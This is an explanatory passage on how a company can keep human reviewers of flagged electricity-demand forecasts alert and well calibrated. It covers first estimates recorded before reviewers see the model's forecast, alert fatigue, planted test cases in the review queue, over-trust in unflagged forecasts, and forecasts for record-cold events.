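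Having reviewers write down their own estimate before they see the model's can reduce over-reliance, according to experiments cited by Ventura and colleagues. Hiding the forecast at first may do little harm. Agarwal and colleagues found that the best policy was to automate the cases where the model was confident and give people the rest, and that also showing people the prediction added almost nothing.

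One objection to asking reviewers for a first estimate is that they may become attached to it. *Human judgment*, a chapter in a forecasting textbook, warns that managers easily trust an initial feeling instead of weighing all the data. The company can ask reviewers to give a reason for their first estimate, and record three numbers for each case: the first estimate, the model's forecast and the final value. If the first estimates are more accurate than the final values, reviewers are deferring too much to the model.

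Reviewers may stop taking flags seriously. If only 3% of flags mark a bad forecast, a reviewer who checks 30 of them has about a 40% chance of finding none. After several days like that, the reviewer may start approving everything quickly. Raising the threshold for flagging or grouping flags with the same cause reduces the number of fruitless reviews.

Planted test cases can show whether reviewers are still paying attention. The company takes a past forecast that turned out badly, or puts a false temperature into a copy of today's input, and adds it to the review queue. Software must remove the planted case before anyone uses the forecast. Twenty planted cases give only a rough measure, since a reviewer who catches 15 of them could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 51% to 91%. Planted cases also increase the number of bad forecasts reviewers see, which may make them more alert.

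**People may trust unflagged forecasts too much.** Pilots in highly automated cockpits sometimes rely on automatic alerts instead of looking for information themselves, and an electricity buyer may likewise take the absence of a flag as proof that a forecast is sound. The endorsements in *Warnings and Endorsements* could encourage this if a company copied them carelessly. For example, a novelty detector would have endorsed a bad forecast on the first morning of the French lockdown.

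The label should therefore describe what the detector has checked, such as "inputs within the usual range", and not use words like "safe" or "verified". The company can also mix its random sample of unflagged forecasts into the review queue, without identifying them, to see what reviewers do without a warning.

**Reviewers may know no more about the event than the model does.** Nobody in the hill town has seen a morning this cold, and experience of ordinary days can mislead people about how far to trust the model. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin found that when people get little feedback on a model's accuracy, they judge it partly by how often it agrees with them on cases where they feel confident. A reviewer who has agreed with the model on a hundred mild mornings may therefore trust it on the record cold one, even though its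 forecasts for mild mornings are little evidence of how well it handles such cold.

The flag should come with evidence from elsewhere, because reviewers can't make up for missing experience by thinking more carefully. The company could show the reviewer how demand behaved in a colder town with similar heating, or how far off the model was on the coldest mornings so far. It can also have reviewers practise on past crises from other regions, with the outcomes hidden until they have made their forecasts. If no such evidence exists, the reviewer should be free to leave the forecast unchanged, mark it as uncertain and advise the buyers to hold more power in reserve.
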